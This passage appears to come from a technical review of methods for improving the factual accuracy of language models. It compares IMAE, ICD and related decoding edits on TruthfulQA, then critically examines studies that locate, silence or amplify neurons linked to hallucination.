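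Copying would change the comparison only slightly and would leave the order of the methods the same. Measured against their own baselines, ICD gained 8.7 points instead of 9.4, and ITI lost about 0.6 points instead of gaining 0.05.

Differences between laboratories can be larger. *Improve Decoding Factuality by Token-wise Cross Layer Entropy of Large Language Models* (2025) reports scores of 33.5 on MC1, 50.6 on MC2 and 24.4 on MC3 for the unedited Llama-2-7B-Chat. Each score is at least 3.4 points below the baseline in the IMAE experiments, and on each measure this gap is wider than IMAE's gain. Differences in prompts or scoring code could explain the gaps. IMAE's gain is still meaningful within one set-up, but its final score of 40.02 cannot be ranked against scores from other papers.

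### Removing parts of the method

Kadotani and colleagues also trained versions of the Llama 2 model with one component missing. The counts below are conversions of their MC1 percentages.

| Version | MC1 questions correct | MC2 | MC3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 302 | 54.62 | 27.95 |
| Full IMAE | 327 | 57.12 | 28.96 |
| No gate | 319 | 55.96 | 29.07 |
| No token filtering | 317 | 55.46 | 28.43 |
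| Gate without its loss | 305 | 54.28 | 27.24 |
| No anti-expert loss | 303 | 54.15 | 27.68 |
| No expert loss | 297 | 54.08 | 26.64 |

The gate contributes little on this benchmark. Without it, the unit acts at full strength on every token, and the model loses 8 of the 25 questions it had gained on MC1. MC3 rises by a negligible 0.11. Token filtering adds about 10 questions. The differences of 8 and 10 questions are both smaller than one standard error (about 14 questions), so another training run could plausibly reverse them.

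Keeping the gate but dropping its loss scores 14 questions worse than having no gate. Kadotani and colleagues do not explain why. Without its own loss, the gate might settle at values that weaken the unit's input so much that the unit has little effect. The scores are close to the original model's, which is consistent with this explanation, but confirming it would require the gate values.

Removing either mode's loss erases almost all of the gain on MC1 and leaves MC2 and MC3 slightly below the original model's scores. The result without the anti-expert loss is also evidence about where the expert mode's target comes from, which the two published versions describe differently. In the December version, a separate model supplies the target. That target would still penalise falsehoods without the anti-expert loss, so the unit should still learn something useful. In the March version, the target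 comes from IMAE's own anti-expert mode, which never learns falsehoods without the loss, so the scores should barely differ from the original model's. Without the loss, the model answered 303 MC1 questions correctly, against 302 for the original, which fits the March description better. This isn't proof, because an ineffective target could have the same result, and a literal reading of the threshold δ = 1.0 would produce such a target.

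Finally, Kadotani and colleagues varied the number of neurons in the added unit from 16 to 8,192, doubling it each time. Scores tended to rise up to 4,096 neurons but no further. They compared these widths on the TruthfulQA questions and describe no separate validation set. If they chose the width from these results, the reported score is probably a little too high, because picking the best of ten settings on the test questions selects partly for luck.

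### Why MC1 and MC2 moved differently

Kadotani and colleagues treat MC1 as the most important score because they consider it closest to greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. They attribute the weaker results on MC2 and MC3 to a trade-off in which IMAE makes the most plausible true answer more probable but some other true answers less probable. DoLa and CD adjust probabilities more gently, which they think helps MC2 and MC3 but does not raise the top answer's probability enough to help MC1.

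The Llama 2 scores can be explained without such a trade-off. Suppose each question has three true answers, and in the net gain of 25 questions, only the best true answer overtakes the false ones while the other two stay where they were. MC3 would then rise by a third of the MC1 gain, or 1.02 points, which is close to the actual rise of 1.01. Some true answers may have lost probability, but the averages are not evidence of it.

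The results on the two newer models are harder to reconcile with this explanation. MC3 rose by 4.7 points on both, while MC1 rose by 2.9 and 2.2. For MC3 to rise more than MC1, true answers other than the best one must on balance have overtaken false ones, which is the opposite of what the trade-off predicts. ICD also raised all three scores by a wide margin on every model, so it is possible to improve all three at once.

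The account of DoLa and CD has a similar problem. MC1 fell by 4 points with DoLa and by almost 9 with CD, so these methods must have pushed false answers above the best true answer on many questions. A gentle adjustment that failed to lift the top answer would have left MC1 roughly unchanged.

Because MC1 depends only on rank, an edit can also raise it by making the top-ranked false answer less probable, without making any true answer more probable. Comparing the probability of each reference answer before and after the edit would show which happened. Kadotani and colleagues had to compute these probabilities to obtain the scores, but they did not publish them.

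### Memory and speed

IMAE's main advantage over ICD is cost. Kadotani and colleagues measured average memory use and the time per token on TruthfulQA:

| | Memory (GB) | Time per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 13.2 | 2.09 |
| ICD | 28.6 (2.2×) | 4.05 (1.9×) |
| ITI | 16.2 (1.2×) | 2.09 (1.0×) |
| DoLa | 15.1 (1.2×) | 2.21 (1.1×) |
| CD | 41.0 (3.1×) | 6.42 (3.1×) |
| IMAE | 18.4 (1.4×) | 2.60 (1.2×) |

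The abstract of the December paper and the official conference record both give memory use as 1.2 times the original. The paper's table and main text give 1.4, which is correct for 18.4 GB against 13.2 GB, and Kadotani and colleagues use 1.4 in the abstract of the March version. The 1.2 may be left over from their 2024 poster, which gave 1.2 as the prototype's parameter ratio and 1.3 as the ratio of generation time.

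The new weights should account for only 2 to 3 GB of the extra 5.2 GB. This assumes 1.1 to 1.6 billion added parameters at two bytes each, which is roughly the size per weight implied by the original model's 13.2 GB. Much of the difference could come from storing the new weights at higher precision. If so, storing them at two bytes each would be an easy way to reduce IMAE's memory use.

The comparison with ICD also depends on the size of ICD's anti-expert. The 2.2 figure is for an anti-expert as large as the original model. Zhang and colleagues also tried a 1.3-billion-parameter anti-expert, which scored higher on MC1 and whose weights would take about 2.6 GB, half of what IMAE adds. ICD would still have to run this second model for every token, so IMAE might still be faster, but nobody seems to have timed the two side by side.

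### Untested uses and later work

Kadotani and colleagues acknowledge that multiple choice gives only a limited view of factuality and name open-ended TruthfulQA as future work. The March version contains no new experiments, so it is unknown whether the edited model writes truer answers, declines more often or writes less fluently. Fluency is a concern because Liu and colleagues' model wrote much less fluently when they subtracted an anti-expert without adding an expert. Free generation would also be a fairer test of the gate, because multiple-choice scores barely measure whether it leaves ordinary words alone, as it is meant to.

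The tests included no other benchmark of factual knowledge and none of general abilities such as reasoning, coding or following instructions. In expert mode, the added units can change the output of every MLP layer on every token, whether or not a prompt asks for facts. All three models had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, so the effect on larger models is also untested.

The claim that IMAE repairs failures of recall is plausible but untested, because Kadotani and colleagues did not separate the questions whose answers the model knew from the rest. In the March version, they also expect further gains from combining IMAE with retrieval, which supplies a model with relevant documents, but they did not try it. The 2024 poster also suggested adding units to only some layers and using the gate values to study when a model tends to hallucinate, but neither later paper includes results on these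 ideas.

IMAE appears to have had no independent replication or extension by December 2026. Kadotani's list of international papers in *Research Interests* includes no sequel, and *DHI*, which appeared a month after the IMAE paper, builds on ICD instead.

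## Which MLP neurons track truth and falsehood

Kadotani and colleagues added a unit to every MLP layer without first looking for existing neurons linked to falsehood. Other researchers have looked for such neurons by recording activations while an unmodified model reads or writes true and false answers. Most used open-weight models with 2 to 13 billion parameters, though one study included models with up to 70 billion.

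### Value vectors that pick the right answer

In their 2026 study of value vectors, Liu and colleagues tested each neuron on multiple-choice questions. They appended each candidate answer to the question, ran the model on each version, and recorded the neuron's activation at the last token. The argmax rule selects the candidate with the highest activation, and the argmin rule selects the one with the lowest. If the activation is 0.4 after answer A, 1.1 after B and 0.7 after C, argmax selects B and argmin selects A.

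Most neurons scored close to chance, but a small minority did much better under one rule or the other. On QASC, a set of eight-option science questions, guessing would get 12.5% right on average, and the probability of guessing 35.1% of 1,000 questions correctly is about 10⁻⁷⁶. Luck cannot explain such a score, even among the roughly 350,000 MLP neurons in Llama-2-7B.

The best neurons were mostly in the middle and final layers, with none in the early ones. This may be because, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports, probes (simple classifiers trained on activations) in early layers mainly detect whether a sentence is affirmative or negated, and a separate truth signal becomes dominant only in the middle layers. Individual neurons have no obvious meaning. When Liu and colleagues used the best value vectors to rank the vocabulary, the top tokens had no visible connection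 to truth.

Their detection method, TruthV, ranks all neurons on 30 labelled examples, keeps the best 0.1% (about 350 in Llama-2-7B), and takes a majority vote among them. They compared it with NoVo, which uses the same examples to select attention heads and votes with the lengths of the heads' output vectors. The "top answer" columns below give the accuracy of choosing the answer with the highest probability. TruthV uses the argmax rule.

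| | Ten datasets: top answer | NoVo | TruthV | TruthfulQA: top answer | NoVo | TruthV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 49.3 | 61.7 | 70.3 | 47.0 | 63.2 | 69.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6 | 52.3 | 58.0 | 39.3 | 58.0 | 60.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 41.0 | 63.3 | 70.3 | 35.7 | 68.7 | 67.3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.7 | 57.8 | 66.0 | 34.9 | 70.0 | 70.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.3 | 60.4 | 70.1 | 43.0 | 58.6 | 68.1 |
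| Gemma-2-9B | 52.1 | 71.9 | 78.4 | 43.8 | 78.1 | 79.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 44.2 | 62.8 | 70.2 | 38.7 | 76.6 | 70.4 |

TruthV beats NoVo by 7.6 points on average across the ten datasets, but by only 1.8 points on TruthfulQA, where NoVo scores higher on Qwen3-4B and Llama-2-13B. Both methods do far better on TruthfulQA than the model's own probabilities. So on many questions where the model gives a false answer a higher probability, its activations still contain information about the right answer that an edit could in principle use.

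Some of these neurons' accuracy may have little to do with facts. Liu and colleagues replaced every noun with a placeholder and retested Gemma-2-2B. Average accuracy fell from 70.3% to 43.6%, where chance is 29.1%. Accuracy on QASC fell almost to chance, but on TruthfulQA it was still 55.1%, keeping about two-thirds of the original margin over chance. The neurons could therefore be used to identify the correct answers to many TruthfulQA questions from wording alone, perhaps from cues such as negation or hedging. Several of the other datasets ask for the most plausible continuation of a scene, so high-scoring neurons there may track plausibility more than truth.

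Thirty examples are also very few for ranking so many neurons. On four-option questions, about 290 of Llama-2-7B's neurons would get at least 16 of 30 right by chance, nearly as many as TruthV keeps, so some of the neurons it keeps probably scored well by chance. Selecting neurons on full training sets usually helped, and raised Llama-3.2-3B's score on QASC from 50.1% to 71.6%, although Liu and colleagues also tuned the number of neurons kept for each dataset in that comparison.

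### Why no single threshold works

TruthV only compares answers to the same question. To see whether a neuron's activation means anything by itself, Liu and colleagues took the most accurate neuron on PIQA, a set of two-option questions about everyday physics, and pooled its activations over all questions. The values for true and false answers overlapped heavily. Each question sets its own baseline, and the truth of the answer shifts the activation only slightly around it. Invented numbers show the problem:

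| | After the true answer | After the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Question 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The argmax rule is right on both questions, but any threshold low enough to accept the true answer to question 2 also accepts the false answer to question 1.

This is a problem for any edit that treats every input alike. Doubling the neuron's activation widens the gap on question 1 from 0.5 to 1.0, but it also adds another 1.6 units of the value vector whichever answer the model is given. A steering vector adds the same amount for either answer and leaves the gap in that layer unchanged. During generation, there are also no finished answers to compare. Unlike a constant multiplier, a unit that receives the layer's input, as in IMAE, could in principle learn to estimate the baseline for each question.

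### How H-neurons are identified

In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) searched for neurons that contribute more when a model's own answer is a hallucination, and named them H-neurons.

1. They sampled ten answers to each question in TriviaQA, a trivia dataset. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always answered correctly and 1,000 that it always answered wrongly without declining.
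2. They used GPT-4o to mark the answer tokens, such as the name in "The answer is Paris".
3. For each neuron and token, they computed a contribution score called CETT.
4. They averaged each neuron's scores over the answer tokens, and separately over the other tokens, to get two sets of features per response.
5. They trained a classifier to separate the answer tokens of hallucinations (label 1) from the other three groups (label 0), namely the answer tokens of correct responses and the remaining tokens of both kinds of response.

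The label formula printed in the paper reverses the labels for correct and hallucinated answers, but the surrounding text gives them as above.

For a neuron with activation aⱼ and value vector vⱼ, in a layer with output m, the contribution score is

CETTⱼ = |aⱼ| ‖vⱼ‖ / ‖m‖

The double bars denote a vector's length. If the activation is −1.43, the value vector has length 0.7 and the layer's output has length 50, the score is about 0.02. An activation of +1.43 would give the same score, because CETT doesn't depend on the activation's sign.

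The classifier is a logistic regression with an L1 penalty. It gives each neuron a weight θⱼ and minimises

prediction error + λ(|θ₁| + |θ₂| + …)

The penalty makes most weights exactly zero, and the neurons with positive weights are the H-neurons. Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the classifier's accuracy plus the model's TriviaQA score when the H-neurons are silenced. This choice therefore also favours sets of neurons that the model can lose without getting worse at trivia.

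The ten-sample filter removes random variation, but it also determines what kind of error the classifier learns. By the six-sample standard of Simhi and colleagues, nearly all the hallucinations in this training set are errors of ignorance. H-neurons may therefore mostly distinguish questions the model can answer from those it can't, rather than turn known facts into false answers.

### How well H-neurons predict errors

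Gao and colleagues tested the classifiers on new TriviaQA questions, web-search questions (NQ-Open), biomedical questions (BioASQ), and questions about things that do not exist, such as an invented medicine (NonExist). The table gives accuracy in percent, with the result for an equal number of random neurons in parentheses. Guessing would score about 50% on the first three sets.

| | H-neurons per 100,000 | TriviaQA | NQ-Open | BioASQ | NonExist |
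|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 10 | 76.9 (62.0) | 70.7 (59.7) | 71.0 (56.0) | 71.9 (56.9) |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 35 | 78.4 (61.7) | 71.5 (56.1) | 75.5 (59.4) | 91.1 (80.9) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 70.1 (56.1) | 63.3 (53.0) | 66.0 (52.9) | 43.1 (50.6) |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 1 | 81.0 (61.1) | 71.3 (56.8) | 69.5 (52.8) | 86.6 (57.4) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 18 | 83.6 (65.2) | 68.6 (58.5) | 72.0 (61.8) | 95.9 (58.2) |
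| Llama-3.3-70B | 1 | 82.7 (68.4) | 67.2 (58.9) | 74.3 (66.9) | 96.7 (69.6) |

On the three sets of real questions, H-neurons beat randomly chosen neurons by 7 to 20 points in every model. In Llama-3.1-8B, about nine neurons were enough to reach 70% on TriviaQA.

The results on invented entities vary more. In Llama-3.1-8B, H-neurons scored 43.1%, below random neurons, although Gao and colleagues write that H-neurons did better in every setting. They don't explain the low score. The classifier may have kept a decision threshold that suited TriviaQA but not these questions. The small number of neurons is probably not the reason, because Mistral-Small used an even smaller share and scored 86.6%. The high scores also need careful interpretation, since random neurons reached 80.9% on Mistral-7B. Random neurons may do this well because a refusal looks very different inside the model from a confident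 answer.

### Evidence that H-neurons arise in pretraining

A chat model starts as a base model, trained only to predict text, and is then trained to follow instructions. Gao and colleagues took the classifiers from the chat models and applied them, without retraining them, to the corresponding base models. They measured performance with AUROC, which needs no threshold, because activations may be larger or smaller overall in a base model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct answer, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The classifiers scored clearly above 0.5 for all six base models on all three sets of real questions, and exceeded 0.86 for the two Mistral models on TriviaQA.

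They also measured how much instruction training had changed each neuron's weights, and ranked the neurons from most changed (0) to least changed (1). H-neurons had an average rank of about 0.97 in Mistral-Small. For the Gemma and Llama models, they reported only that the averages were above 0.58, where 0.5 would be typical, so H-neurons in those models may have changed only slightly less than other neurons. The measure includes the up- and down-projections but not the gate projection, which also determines when a neuron is active.

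The transfer to base models is the stronger evidence. It suggests that instruction training did not create the difference these neurons detect. We would expect this if the neurons track missing knowledge, since base models also lack some facts.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained H-neuron classifiers in six domains and tested each one in all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 when classifiers were tested in the domain they were trained in and 0.563 when they were tested in other domains. The table shows averages over the models, with training domains as rows and test domains as columns.

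| | General | Legal | Financial | Science | Moral | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 0.861 | 0.582 | 0.617 | 0.604 | 0.634 | 0.510 |
| Legal | 0.525 | 0.796 | 0.556 | 0.698 | 0.552 | 0.517 |
| Financial | 0.526 | 0.595 | 0.811 | 0.560 | 0.602 | 0.494 |
| Science | 0.559 | 0.722 | 0.542 | 0.802 | 0.572 | 0.523 |
| Moral | 0.601 | 0.578 | 0.618 | 0.547 | 0.846 | 0.530 |
| Code | 0.470 | 0.507 | 0.508 | 0.542 | 0.508 | 0.585 |

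In individual models, some classifiers scored far below chance on subjects they were not trained on. A classifier trained on code scored 0.210 on moral questions in Nemotron-Mini-4B, and one trained on legal questions scored 0.256 on moral questions in Phi-3.5-mini. Some test sets were tiny (one had 26 answers), but the Phi result is based on 192 answers, so it is unlikely to be noise.

Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different domains involve different hallucination neurons, and that legal and science questions transfer best because both need structured reasoning. But the domains also differ in answer format, and legal and science are the only two multiple-choice tasks. The general questions require free-form answers. The financial, moral and code tasks require a label, such as whether a piece of code is vulnerable, and a wrong label is hardly a hallucination in the usual sense.

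Format could also explain the scores below chance. Suppose a model's errors are mostly "yes" on one task and mostly "no" on another. A neuron that is active whenever the model is about to say "yes" would predict errors on the first task and correct answers on the second. Vaddi and Vaddi did not test this explanation. Unlike CETT, their contribution score keeps the sign and does not divide by the length of the layer's output.

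Transfer seems to work better when only the subject changes than when the model has to produce a different kind of output. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, tested all six transfers between TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open on Gemma-3-4B, and every AUROC was above chance, from 0.626 to 0.868. This agrees with the accuracy Gao and colleagues found on biomedical questions.

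Yet even within one task, a signal that detects one kind of error can miss others. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, trained probes on the residual stream of Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in the references it wrote. Probes for a single field, such as the author or the year, reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.92 on that field but only 0.46 to 0.59 on the others. An edit based on trivia questions might therefore fail to reduce invented author names in references.

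### Why the selected neurons are not unique

The L1 penalty has a known weakness when features are correlated. Suppose that two neurons always have the same contribution score, and that their weights in the classifier must add up to 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1) all give the same predictions and the same penalty, so the choice between them is arbitrary. If the first neuron's scores are 1% larger, a weight of about 0.99 on that neuron alone gives the same predictions, so the penalty favours giving it all the weight. A small change in the data could reverse this. The L2 penalty, which adds up squared weights, is 1 for (1, 0) but only 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5), so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

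Cavus and colleagues checked whether this happens with H-neurons. They repeated the identification on Gemma-3-4B with three datasets, using a simpler procedure that labelled whole responses, and selected 22 neurons in total.

- **Correlation:** 19 of the 22 had a correlation above 0.7, positive or negative, with at least one neuron that the classifier had not selected.
- **Stability:** They refitted the classifier on resampled data and compared the selections by Jaccard similarity, the number of shared neurons divided by the number in either set. The averages were 0.45 to 0.69. For two sets of ten neurons, 0.47 means that they share about six.
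- **Choice of penalty:** Only 0–25% of the neurons selected with the L1 penalty were among the same number of top neurons under the L2 penalty.
- **Overlap between datasets:** TriviaQA and BioASQ shared four neurons, far more than chance would produce, but no neuron appeared for all three datasets.

The number of H-neurons also depends on the procedure used to find them. Cavus and colleagues found 9 in Gemma-3-4B with TriviaQA in their main run, while the share Gao and colleagues report for the same model and dataset corresponds to about 35.

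Chen and colleagues combined the two penalties, a method called the elastic net, and repeated the fit to keep only the neurons that it selected consistently. This makes the list more reproducible, but it doesn't show which neurons in a correlated group affect the answer.

The signal is spread over many neurons. In *NeuroActiSep*, Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) predicted errors from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. They used CounterFact, a set of simple factual statements, to select several thousand neurons in each of three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Classifiers that used these neurons reached AUROCs of 0.83 to 0.84 on TriviaQA and 0.70 to 0.77 on TruthfulQA, about as good as classifiers that used the residual stream. But on CounterFact itself, random sets of the same size did slightly better than the selected ones in all three models.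 Selection helped most with very small sets, which may be why it made such a difference for Gao and colleagues.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found the same on medical questions. In four models, 500 random neurons from the best layer came within 0.01 AUROC of the best probe. The most predictive neurons also changed with position in the text, and the top 50 at two positions had a Jaccard similarity of at most 0.03.

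### From prediction to a place to edit

A neuron can predict errors without causing them. Suppose one neuron makes a false name more likely, while another responds to unfamiliar names and makes "I don't know" more likely. Both contribute more when the model is wrong, and CETT would score them alike because it ignores the sign of the activation. Silencing the first could make the model more truthful, but silencing the second would make it less truthful. The result from Derogar Odolou and colleagues makes the second kind plausible, because a signal present before the answer begins may reflect how much information the model has about the subject.

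Redundancy is another difficulty. If 19 of 22 selected neurons are closely correlated with neurons outside the selection, silencing the 22 may leave most of the signal in place. Correlated neurons can also have different value vectors, so two equally good predictors could affect the output quite differently.

The evidence about layers is also only a rough guide to where to edit. Truth becomes readable in the middle and late layers, but the mistake may start earlier, for example if an early layer fails to retrieve a fact. An edit at the most predictive layer might then come too late to restore that fact.

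Predicting truthfulness from neuron activations gives researchers a short list of candidate neurons and a way to flag doubtful answers without changing the model. To find out which candidates influence the answer, researchers need to change their activations and compare the result with the same change to random neurons in the same layers.

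## What happens to accuracy when those neurons are silenced or amplified

Neurons that predict false answers do not necessarily cause them, so researchers change the neurons' activations and see whether the answers change. But silencing any group of neurons can damage a model in ways unrelated to truth, so researchers also need to silence an equal number of random neurons from the same layers. If the selected neurons are all in the middle layers and the random ones come from the whole model, a difference in accuracy could be due to the choice of layers rather than the specific neurons.

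Silencing random neurons from the same layer may still be too weak a control. Most neurons contribute little to any one token, and selection methods tend to pick the ones that contribute a lot, so silencing random neurons usually removes less from the layer's output than silencing the selected ones.

### Silencing "truth neurons"

In *Truth Neurons*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons that support true answers in six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. They used a two-option version of TruthfulQA with 790 questions. For each question, the model sees one true and one false answer and replies with A or B.

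They scored neurons with integrated gradients, which estimates how much a neuron contributes to a probability p. The method moves the neuron's activation in small steps from a baseline a₀ to its actual value a, and measures at each step how sensitive p is to the activation. The neuron's attribution is

(a − a₀) × (average of ∂p/∂a over the steps)

Li and colleagues computed this attribution for the letter of the true answer and for the letter of the false answer, then subtracted the second from the first. For example, if the activation rises from 0 to 2 and the average sensitivities are 0.05 and −0.04, the attributions are 0.10 and −0.08, and the difference is 0.18. A neuron that only makes the model more likely to reply with a letter, whichever letter it is, raises both probabilities equally, so its difference is zero.

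The selection then had four steps:

1. They kept only the questions that the model answered correctly.
2. For each question, they kept neurons whose score exceeded a set percentage of the highest score.
3. They kept the neurons that passed this test on at least 40% of the questions.
4. They selected neurons on one half of the questions and used the other half to test whether the average difference was above zero.

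Finally, they set the activations of the remaining neurons to zero and repeated the TruthfulQA test ten times, shuffling the order of the answers. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after silencing. Guessing would score 50% on TruthfulQA and TriviaQA and 25% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test with four options per question.

| | Neurons silenced | TruthfulQA | Random neurons silenced | TriviaQA | MMLU |
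|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35 | 65.67 → 58.59 | 65.91 | 63.51 → 62.90 | 62.10 → 62.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 114 | 55.55 → 49.90 | 55.47 | 58.60 → 55.16 | 51.87 → 44.54 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 655 | 50.76 → 49.38 | 51.42 | 60.07 → 59.46 | 50.81 → 28.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 37 | 62.15 → 43.31 | 62.10 | 70.15 → 62.41 | 61.29 → 53.85 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 181 | 58.06 → 50.04 | 58.46 | 63.39 → 52.09 | 45.21 → 44.73 |
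| OLMo-2-13B | 75 | 61.89 → 49.35 | 61.85 | 59.09 → 49.88 | 58.68 → 55.73 |

Silencing 37 truth neurons lowered Llama-3.1-8B's TruthfulQA score by almost 19 points, while silencing 37 random neurons did not change it. However, the random neurons were drawn from the whole model, while the truth neurons were mostly in the middle layers.

The TruthfulQA drops also partly result from how Li and colleagues tuned the method. For each model, they adjusted the percentage in step 2 until silencing had a noticeable effect and the model could still follow instructions, settling on values from 1% for Qwen2.5-3B to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B. Splitting the questions in half protects the statistical test in step 4 from circularity, but it doesn't correct for this tuning. The drops on TriviaQA and MMLU are better evidence because the neurons were selected using only TruthfulQA. However, Li and colleagues ran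 no random control on those two tests.

It is less clear that the neurons represent truth. All three tests require a letter as the answer, so neurons that help a model match its chosen answer to a letter would produce the same pattern. In OLMo-2-7B, silencing the neurons barely changed accuracy on TruthfulQA, which was already near chance, but reduced accuracy on MMLU almost to chance. This looks more like damage to the model's ability to answer four-option questions than a loss of truthfulness. Llama-3.1-8B fell below 50% on TruthfulQA, but a model that could no longer distinguish true from false answers should score about 50%. It may have started to favor false answers, or some of its replies may no longer have been valid letters. A test with free-form answers would help settle the question.

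Li and colleagues applied attribution to attention modules as well as MLP layers. They show how the neurons are distributed across layers but not how many belong to each kind of module, so the loss of accuracy cannot be attributed to MLP neurons alone. They also only silenced the neurons, so the study shows that models lose accuracy without them, but not that any change to them would make a model more truthful.

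### Scaling H-neurons

When Gao and colleagues scaled H-neurons, they measured compliance with requests, not factual accuracy. Two later groups measured accuracy, and neither found that silencing H-neurons reduced errors.

Vaddi and Vaddi multiplied the activations of H-neurons by factors from 0 to 3 in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 new questions in each of their six domains. Setting the activations to zero raised the hallucination rate by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316), or about 7 answers out of 3,600. Tripling them lowered the rate by 0.06 points. The 95% range for silencing, estimated from the p-value, is roughly −0.2 to +0.6 points, which rules out a large average effect in these tests. However, improvements in some domains could have cancelled losses in others.

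Cavus and colleagues silenced and doubled H-neurons in Gemma and MedGemma, a medical version of Gemma, using 500 questions and five random seeds. The table shows the share of answers that their automatic judge marked correct.

| | Unedited | H-neurons silenced | H-neurons doubled | Random same-layer neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, TriviaQA (9 neurons) | 0.496 | 0.472 | 0.490 | 0.482 |
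| MedGemma-4B, BioASQ (7 neurons) | 0.486 | 0.477 | 0.467 | 0.504 |

Silencing H-neurons lowered accuracy in both models, the opposite of what we would expect if they caused false answers. Cavus and colleagues conclude that H-neurons have a causal effect beyond that of random neurons, but the evidence is weak. On TriviaQA, silencing H-neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points and silencing random neurons lowered it by 1.4, a difference of 5 questions out of 500. On BioASQ, silencing random neurons raised accuracy by 1.8 points, twice the size of the change from silencing H-neurons.

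The p-value for TriviaQA, below 0.001, compares silencing with the unedited model, not with the random control. It is also probably too small, because the test seems to have pooled the five runs and counted the same questions up to five times. Without pooling, a net loss of 12 questions out of 500 could reach that level only if nearly every changed answer changed for the worse. The runs seem to have used the same questions, because baseline accuracy varied by only about 0.003 between them, while fresh samples of 500 would vary by about 0.022.

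The judge's treatment of refusals matters even more. It checks whether the response contains the reference answer and marks any explicit refusal as incorrect. Cavus and colleagues describe this rule for labelling the training data, and they seem to have used the same judge for the interventions. If so, a lower score doesn't necessarily mean more false answers. Suppose the unedited model never declines and answers 50.4% of the questions falsely. If the silenced model declines 10% and gets 47.2% right, only 42.8% of its answers are false. Judged accuracy has fallen, but the model has become more truthful by TruthfulQA's standard. This could realistically happen, since a less compliant model might decline more often. Counting refusals separately would show whether it did.

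Vankadaru and colleagues found a similar lack of control on medical questions. They steered four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four datasets, changing activations in the layer where errors were easiest to detect. Steering the selected neurons changed the output by 0.012 on average, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, and the 95% interval for the difference just included zero. Stronger steering did not make correct answers more likely, and none of the 16 comparisons with controls was significant after correction. Some tests had fewer than 50 hallucinated answers and could have missed a real effect, but the larger tests showed no advantage either.

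### Why damage is easier than improvement

Redundancy can explain why silencing H-neurons has so little effect. Suppose the model's final score for a false answer is 2.0 higher than for the true one, and ten neurons each contribute 0.2 to that gap. Silencing three of them reduces the gap to 1.4, so the model still gives the false answer. The L1 penalty leaves correlated neurons out of the selection, and these can keep the false answer ahead when the selected neurons are silenced.

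Silencing a group of neurons can also lower accuracy even when amplifying the group doesn't raise it. Suppose the true answer leads the false one by 1.0, and the group contributes 2.0 to that lead. Silencing the group puts the false answer ahead by 1.0. Doubling its activations raises the lead to 3.0, but accuracy stays the same because the model was already right.

Doubling the neurons' activations can improve accuracy only on questions that the model gets wrong. On some of these, the neurons may be inactive, so doubling has no effect. On others, they may support the false answer, perhaps because the model learned it as a fact, and doubling makes the error worse. Doubling helps only if the neurons already favour the true answer but too weakly. *Selective Neuron Amplification in Transformer Language Models* (2026) bases its case for amplification on this last situation, in which a model has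 an ability, such as arithmetic, but does not activate it strongly enough. Before selecting neurons, Li and colleagues discarded all the questions that the models got wrong, so their results do not show which situation is most common.

The same problem affects directions in activation space, where a direction that detects errors well may be a poor one to amplify. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) added truth directions to the output of one MLP layer. Most domain-specific directions made the model slightly more truthful, but the general direction, which distinguished true from false across domains, made it less truthful.

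### Edits that raised accuracy

In their study of fabricated references, Chen and colleagues silenced neurons in Qwen2.5-32B that predicted errors in a particular field of a reference, such as the title. Silencing 224 title neurons raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and silencing 78 author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. The same treatment lowered the accuracy of years and venues and barely changed it for DOIs (document identifiers).

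These gains come from few references. The percentages match 74 correct titles out of 97 before the edit and 82 out of 99 after it, and an increase from 17 to 23 for authors. The effects were also not very specific. Silencing the year neurons improved author accuracy almost as much (to 23.2%) and slightly reduced year accuracy. Silencing random neurons reduced title accuracy to 59.9%, although it had almost no effect in most other studies. This may be because even a tiny edit can lead the model to write a different list of references, in which case the unedited model's list may have been unusually good.

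Amplifying the title neurons fourfold reduced title accuracy by 72 points, to 4.7%, whereas silencing them raised it by 6.5 points. Silencing removes a neuron's normal contribution and fourfold amplification adds three times that contribution, so if the effects were proportional, amplification would have reduced accuracy by about 20 points. After amplification, no author list was correct and accuracy on the other fields also fell sharply, so the edit probably disrupted the model's writing of references in general. Chen and colleagues did not amplify random neurons for comparison.

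Removing a neuron can also help because the neuron was suppressing a fact. In *Darkness Visible* (2026), silencing "knowledge neurons" raised the probability of the correct word on 17 of 20 factual prompts, by up to 24.3 percentage points. An earlier method had selected these neurons with integrated gradients. The paper's explanation is that they belong to a larger group that favours common function words, which helps on ordinary text but hurts on rare facts. Removing the whole group made the model's general predictions worse, raising perplexity by 2.1%.

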